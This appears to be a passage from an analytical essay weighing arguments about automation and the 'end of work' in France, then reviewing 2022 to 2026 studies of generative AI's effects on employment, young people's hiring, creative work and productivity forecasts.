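Harribey, an economist who writes for the campaign group Attac, begins by arguing that if machines were replacing people quickly, output per hour of work should be rising quickly. In rich countries it grew by about 5% a year after the war but by only about 1% in the 2010s. This is a better argument against the end of work than the example of Tiberius, and Bouzou's supporters could use it. But they would also have to accept that machines which barely raise productivity will not bring much of the growth that is supposed to create new jobs.

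Harribey then looks at two centuries of French history, during which output per hour grew by a factor of about 30, total output grew by a factor of about 26, and each worker's hours fell by about half. The number of jobs equals total output divided by the product of output per hour and hours per worker, so it grew by a factor of 26 / (30 × ½), or about 1.73, which Harribey gives as a rise of 75%. If hours per worker had stayed the same, all else being equal, the factor would have been 26 / 30, and France would have lost about 13% of its jobs.

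The calculation is neat, but it can't show that shorter hours created the jobs, because people still working twelve hours a day would have produced, earned and spent more. The French population also roughly doubled over the period. Still, it estimates how much shorter hours may have contributed, which is awkward for Bouzou, who ends his book dreaming of people who find Sunday too long.

The two men also disagree about unemployment. The publisher blames the labour market and training, while Harribey blames shareholders for taking most of the small gains in productivity. Neither explanation is enough alone. Britain and the United States also had demanding shareholders in 2016, but their unemployment was about half of France's.

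Harribey is close to Jutzet on basic income. Liogier proposed 1,000 to 1,800 euros a month for adults and less for minors. Harribey estimates that this would cost 690 to 1,200 billion euros a year. The lower figure is about what France spent on all social protection, and the higher one is close to the entire disposable income of French households. Harribey also has objections that Jutzet would not share, including that the income would give governments a reason to weaken labour law, as he thought they had begun to do in 2016. Bouzou supported the ordinances that went further the following year.

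The sociologist Antonio Casilli wrote about the human work behind automation in *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for robots"), published in 2019. According to Martin Gibert's review in La Vie des idées, which does not mention Bouzou, Casilli expects work to move onto digital platforms, where it is harder to see. Drivers and couriers are the visible part. Casilli also counts about 100 million people worldwide, including 260,000 in France, who do tiny paid tasks such as labelling videos or transcribing scanned documents, often to train AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for these tasks, they work at home for very little pay, without meeting one another or knowing who the customer is.

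Casilli goes further and counts liking a post on Facebook as unpaid work, because it adds to data that the company sells to advertisers. His best evidence is that "click farms" pay people to do the same thing. Gibert is not fully convinced, because users get a free service in return. He also wonders what would happen to the argument if AI no longer needed labelled data. But the paid tasks alone cast doubt on Bouzou's figures, because under the ILO's one-hour rule, an hour spent labelling videos at home can count as much as a full-time job in a hospital.

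Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who spent about ten years studying the car industry, is the closest of the three to Bouzou on the main question. The first chapter of Carbonell (2022), *Le futur du travail*, is called "The end of work will not take place" and does not mention Bouzou. Carbonell argues that employers use new technology to replace workers, but also to change the skills a job needs, make people work harder, and watch them more closely.

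His best example comes from supermarket warehouses. Order pickers used to carry a paper list and decide how to stack each pallet. They learned where everything was and how much it weighed, and took some pride in a well-built load. Then employers gave them headsets, and a computer voice now tells them which box to pick up next. They work 10 to 15% faster because their hands and eyes are free, but they can no longer plan the pallet, and the job has lost most of its skill.

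### Counting jobs and judging them

The headset is a good test of Bouzou's optimism because it is a clear case of a machine complementing workers. Jutzet writes that the new economy gives people "a central place" alongside machines. The pickers are central to the warehouse, but their job is worse than it was.

Total employment can stay the same even when many jobs change, as an older example that Carbonell takes from the sociologist Pierre Naville shows. When a chemical plant automated its production, the number of production workers fell from 700 to 550 and the number of maintenance workers rose from 300 to 450, so total employment stayed at 1,000. The remaining production workers had to learn a different job. Carbonell adds that employers sometimes find it simpler to dismiss people than to retrain them.

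Carbonell complains that enthusiasts for new technology take little interest in "the nature and quality" of the jobs it may create. The objection to Bouzou would be that he answered the easier question of how many jobs there will be. This is a fair criticism of the statistics in Jutzet's review, which all measure how many people have work. It is less fair to Bouzou's wider argument, since he wanted a very large training effort and expected many of the new jobs to be in care. He also wrote about bad jobs, mainly office jobs, in *La Comédie (in)humaine* (2018), a popular attack on pointless meetings and procedures in companies that he published with the philosopher Julia de Funès.

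Carbonell's cases show that employers can use technology to make work worse, but not how often they do. Some of his own examples suggest the opposite. The number of American bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 550,000 between 1980 and 2010 despite the spread of cash machines, and the tellers spent less time handling money and more with customers. He also plays down some job losses. He says French supermarkets mostly added self-checkouts when they opened or enlarged a shop, and cut staff by not replacing cashiers who left. But the self-checkouts may have allowed them to manage without those cashiers.

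Carbonell does not think that all work is becoming insecure either. Willemez (2022), who reviewed *Le futur du travail* for the journal *Travail et Emploi*, explains that Carbonell rejects the idea of a new class of permanently precarious workers and sees platform couriers as modern pieceworkers. Carbonell also rejects a universal income. He wants shorter hours and democratic decisions about what people produce and how. In the book's first chapter, he even asks trade unions to demand more automation, as long as it removes the most painful tasks and reduces working time. Bouzou and Carbonell would both welcome automation, but Carbonell would use the gains to give people more free time.

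A liberal would probably ask who gets to decide what a good job is. In *The new frontiers of work in the digital age*, Flichy (2017) argues that critics of "uberisation" overlook how many people want more autonomy and look for it in digital work. Bouzou similarly told the Assemblée nationale that part of the population wants to work independently, while French unions and employers' organisations deal mainly with employees. Landier added that many Uber drivers were young people from poor suburbs with little access to good jobs. The platform let them try the work without much training, he said, and those who found that it paid stayed while the others left.

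This is a serious reply, because a job that looks bad to a sociologist may be the best one a person has been offered, and closing it down would not produce a better one. But people also stay in a job because they have nowhere else to go, so a driver's staying does not prove that the work pays well. At the hearing, Simonnet accused Landier of presenting drivers' earnings as twice the minimum wage without deducting their costs. Landier denied making the comparison and said that his figure was what drivers took in after Uber's charges, with the tax treatment of their vehicles discussed separately.

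The liberal's other reply is that full employment improves jobs by itself. When employers are short of staff, a picker who hates the headset can work elsewhere, so the warehouse has to pay more or treat people better. This seems right, and it justifies Bouzou's interest in the number of jobs better than Carbonell allows. But it was little help to a French picker in 2017, when unemployment was still high. The argument is also weaker for people who label videos at home, because a platform can find someone in another country to do the same task. When a deputy asked Bouzou in 2023 how he would improve the self-employed status that many platform workers have, he said that he was not a specialist and would rather not answer.

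## The book's claims against the evidence on generative AI, 2022 to 2026

When Bouzou answered the deputies' questions in April 2023, ChatGPT had been available for five months. He had written his book about weak AI. Generative AI produces text, code, images or sound on request, so it can do some of the work that Bouzou expected people to keep. It has had little visible effect on total employment so far. The clearest changes concern young people looking for a permanent job.

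### Total employment

OFCE's *Houle énergétique et vents d'incertitude* (2026) puts French unemployment at 7.9%, 0.6 points higher than a year earlier but well below its level when the book came out. The American rate was 4.4% in December 2025, up from 3.6% in the month ChatGPT was released. Rises of this size are common when an economy slows, and they are far too small to support the end-of-work thesis.

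Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, reviewed the research for the French Treasury. Of the five recent studies of total employment they list, three found no effect, one found either no effect or a slight gain in Europe, and one found a fall in Britain. They say the total has moved so little because only about a fifth of EU firms had adopted AI in 2025, and because firms that adopt it tend to create more jobs than they cut. As with industrial robots, some of those jobs come at the expense of competitors.

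In the United States, AI accounted for between 4.5% and 6.2% of the redundancies that employers announced in 2025. Even these figures may be too high. In a survey cited by Chopard and colleagues, 59% of American business leaders admitted to giving AI as the reason for hiring freezes, perhaps because it sounds better than weak sales.

French firms are now adopting generative AI quickly. According to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, more than two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using it in early 2026, mostly general-purpose tools for tasks like administration and sales. Over the next three years, firms expect bigger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their prices.

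The answer about prices counts against Bouzou's argument, because the productivity effect depends largely on lower prices. If a firm needs less labour but charges the same, its customers have no new reason to buy. The savings go to profits or wages, and create jobs only where the recipients spend or invest them. The firms may be wrong, though, since competition can force them to cut prices whatever their managers plan.

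### Young people's hiring

The publisher's claim that new technologies cause no unemployment anywhere looks weakest for people in their twenties. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, reported the results of a joint study by the Banque de France and a research centre at the business school HEC. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* describes the method. The researchers used administrative records to follow permanent hires, and the endings of permanent contracts, from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model scored how much of each occupation's work AI could do, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. The researchers then compared the most and least exposed occupations:

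| Change since November 2022, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Endings of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

Hiring of young people fell 7.5% in the least exposed occupations, which serve as the comparison group. This is an estimate of how much hiring would have fallen in the exposed occupations without AI, and it leaves a gap of 20.8 points that could be due to AI. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap is only 3.8 points among older workers and that the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. About a quarter of that drop would have occurred if their hiring had fallen at the same rate as in the least exposed occupations.

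A fall in hiring this large need not mean a large fall in jobs. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, and each year 200 join and 200 leave. If hires fall by 28.3% and departures by 23%, about 143 join and 154 leave, so the occupation shrinks by only about 1% a year. Part of the fall in hiring may be people staying in their jobs, because a young developer who changes employer counts as one departure and one hire. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment in firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment in other firms. The introduction to an interview with Antoine Bertheau, in Atlantico's *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026), describes a market that is freezing at the point of entry, without a wave of layoffs. Such a freeze still hurts new graduates who don't have a job.

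Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation. The European Central Bank began raising rates in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, and software firms and consultancies had hired heavily after the pandemic. If the occupations most exposed to AI are also those hit hardest by expensive credit, the comparison will overstate AI's effect. Young people also tend to suffer first in any slowdown, so the age pattern does not distinguish between the two explanations.

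French and American figures for computer programming make AI a more likely cause. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in programming began to fall about two years ago while output kept rising, and that the fall seems to have affected mostly young entrants. Weak demand would normally have reduced output too. But over-hiring in 2021 could also explain the pattern, since firms with too many staff could produce more with fewer people, at least for a while.

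The best-known American study deals with interest rates more directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, at Stanford, used payroll records covering millions of workers in tens of thousands of firms, according to Kaohoon International's *Shifting in Job Market*. They compared workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The French site Developpez.com reported an updated figure of 19% in *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, with experienced workers largely spared. These falls are relative, so if employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, the 19% figure would mean an actual fall of about 11%. The method also does not remove every effect of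 interest rates, because a firm short of money may cancel software projects before it cuts warehouse work.

Other researchers find much smaller effects. A study that Developpez.com covered in *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés* found no evidence that AI had replaced young graduates on a significant scale. Most of the differences between groups from 2022 to 2026 were not statistically significant, although a real effect can also fail to reach significance in a small sample. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations. In Sweden, however, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports a decline in young people's employment, particularly among software developers and customer service staff.

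Some of this disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a translator but works in a café is missing from the hiring figures for translators but does not count as unemployed. Exposure to AI is also hard to define. Chopard and colleagues reproduce an American comparison of five measures of exposure. Only two show a significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers, of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

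French unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI. The publisher was writing about 2017, so none of this evidence proves the original claim false, but it does make the claim unsafe as a general rule. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get the jobs they trained for, even if many of them found other work.

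### Art, company and dexterity

Artistic creation has held up worst of the advantages that Jutzet lists. The book's example of a program that struggles to think up a joke is out of date. In 2024, the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave ChatGPT and ordinary people the same comic prompts, and raters found its jokes funnier than most of the human ones. In a second test, its satirical headlines did about as well as real ones from *The Onion*. Gorenz and Schwarz used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

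Generative AI can make things that people were paid to make, and there are signs that it has also taken work from them. In January 2024, 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators who answered a survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu avoided this problem by counting job advertisements on a large freelance platform. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image creation fell by 17% relative to those for manual-intensive work.

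Carl Frey, known for the 47% estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that even before ChatGPT, translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translators would have found work between 2010 and 2023. The most exposed occupations in the French study include translators and people in the two fields where Bouzou has made his career, journalism and economic studies.

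Cheaper design creates more work for designers only if the extra design still requires them. OpenAI's economists estimate that the price elasticity of demand for graphic design is above 1, which in the weaving example meant more weavers. But that calculation assumed that every extra metre of cloth still needed a weaver. A shopkeeper who makes a poster with an image generator uses more design without hiring a designer, as Susskind expected.

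The evidence on social contact is more mixed. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of doctors. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of the comparisons and rated them much more empathetic. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies in their spare time, so this was not a fair test of a consultation. Later experiments by Matan Rubin and colleagues found that people valued the same AI-written reply more when they thought a person had sent it. Many people evidently want to know that someone cares, which protects the jobs of nurses and therapists better than those of people who handle refunds by chat. Customer service staff are one of the groups losing ground in Sweden.

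Physical work has done best, as one would expect from Moravec's paradox. Chopard and colleagues rate physical tasks as the least exposed for now and social tasks as moderately exposed. Health care and social assistance supplied most of the net growth in American jobs in 2025. Bouzou was right to expect new jobs in care, though an ageing population explains them better than creative destruction. Many of these jobs pay badly.

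Bouzou's firm, Asterès, has studied AI use among people who work with their hands. FAFCEA, a fund that pays for the training of craft business owners, commissioned the firm's *L'Intelligence Artificielle et les chefs d'entreprise artisanale* (2024), by Elie Kruk and Charles-Antoine Schwerer. They surveyed about 1,200 owners online and found that 27% used AI, which saved them an average of 2.1 hours a week. The owners spent ten hours a week on management tasks such as quotes, invoices and customer messages. The survey focused on these tasks because AI was likely to affect them more than the craft itself.

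The 27% is probably a little high because builders, only 16% of whom used AI, made up 21% of the sample but 48% of craft businesses. Weighting each trade by its true share gives about 23%. The time savings are also the owners' own estimates. Still, this is a good example of complementarity. Two-thirds of the owners have no employees, so when AI writes an invoice, they can spend more time on their trade or work fewer hours, and nobody loses a job.

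### The labour-market remedy

France carried out much of what Bouzou had asked for. The 2017 ordinances capped the damages for unfair dismissal and gave company-level agreements more weight. A 2018 law reformed vocational training and apprenticeships, and the state launched a skills plan worth nearly 15 billion euros. Unemployment fell from 9.4% in 2017 to 7.3% in 2023, its lowest annual level since 1982, according to Verdugo's *L'IA et l'emploi*.

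This apparent success may not be due to the remedy. Verdugo adds that unemployment in the European Union was also the lowest on record in 2023. It had fallen by about two points since 2017, as it had in France, although most member countries had not passed anything like the French reforms. The comparison is rough, because unemployment was higher in Spain and Italy than in Germany and had more room to fall. The official committee that evaluated the ordinances could not isolate their effect on hiring either.

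Apprenticeships probably made more difference. The number of new contracts rose from about 300,000 in 2017 to about 850,000 in 2023, and since an apprentice counts as employed, this raised employment directly. Bouzou got the training effort he wanted, but the state also paid employers up to 8,000 euros per apprentice, so the boom is as much evidence for subsidies as for freeing up the labour market.

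The improvement has not lasted, as unemployment has risen since 2023 even though the main reforms are still in force. The labour market and training therefore cannot be the "sole culprits". Young people remain a weak point. At a DG Trésor seminar, Veerle Miranda reported that 35% of French 15- to 24-year-olds had a job, against an OECD average of 42%. This is partly because they study for longer, but their unemployment rate was also above average.

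Training also has a new problem, because AI now does many of the routine tasks that firms used to give beginners to learn from. A course can replace some of that experience, but Chopard and colleagues report concern about a future shortage of people able to fill senior posts.

### What economists expect next

Axelle Arquié, an economist at the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, which studies jobs that technology threatens or creates, gives the most worrying figures for France. According to Channelwise's *How AI is redrawing the map of work*, the observatory and the credit insurer Coface broke 923 occupations down into tasks. Arquié and her co-authors estimate that generative AI puts 3.8% of the tasks in French jobs at risk of automation today, rising to 16.3% in two to five years. If firms widely adopt agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own, then in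 more than 40% of occupations, over 30% of the tasks could become automatable.

SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026) reports the study as finding that AI threatens nearly five million French jobs by the end of the decade. That figure looks like 16.3% of France's roughly 30 million jobs, but the 16.3% is a share of tasks. Many readers made a similar mistake with Frey and Osborne's 47%. If machines took over 16.3% of the work, firms would need to produce about 19% more to keep everyone working the same hours. Growth of that size would be difficult for the French economy in five years, though not in twenty.

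Chopard and colleagues expect something closer to Bouzou's creative destruction. They point out that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, and that firms need time to reorganise before they benefit from a new one. They also cite work by Aghion, Bunel and others on French firms that had adopted AI before ChatGPT. It found that AI could support employment even in occupations where it replaced some tasks, particularly when firms used it for cybersecurity or to improve production. This evidence is encouraging, but the systems studied were much weaker than later ones.

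Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu estimated a total gain of roughly 0.55% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel expect 0.8% to 1.3% a year, which adds up to between 8% and 14% over the decade. (Asterès cites both estimates but mistakes Acemoglu's ten-year total for an annual rate.) Bouzou's argument depends on something like the higher estimate, because growth has to fund the new jobs. But faster gains would also force more people to change jobs at once.

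It is also unclear how long older and manual workers will stay protected. At an Assemblée nationale round table in April 2026, whose speakers included Arquié and Bunel, deputies heard that firms start by limiting hiring while a technology is immature. If agentic AI works as promised, senior posts could be next, and advances in robotics could later affect manual work. In that case, the hiring figures for people in their twenties would be an early sign of what other workers will face. If expensive credit caused most of the decline instead, young people's hiring in the exposed occupations should recover when the economy does.
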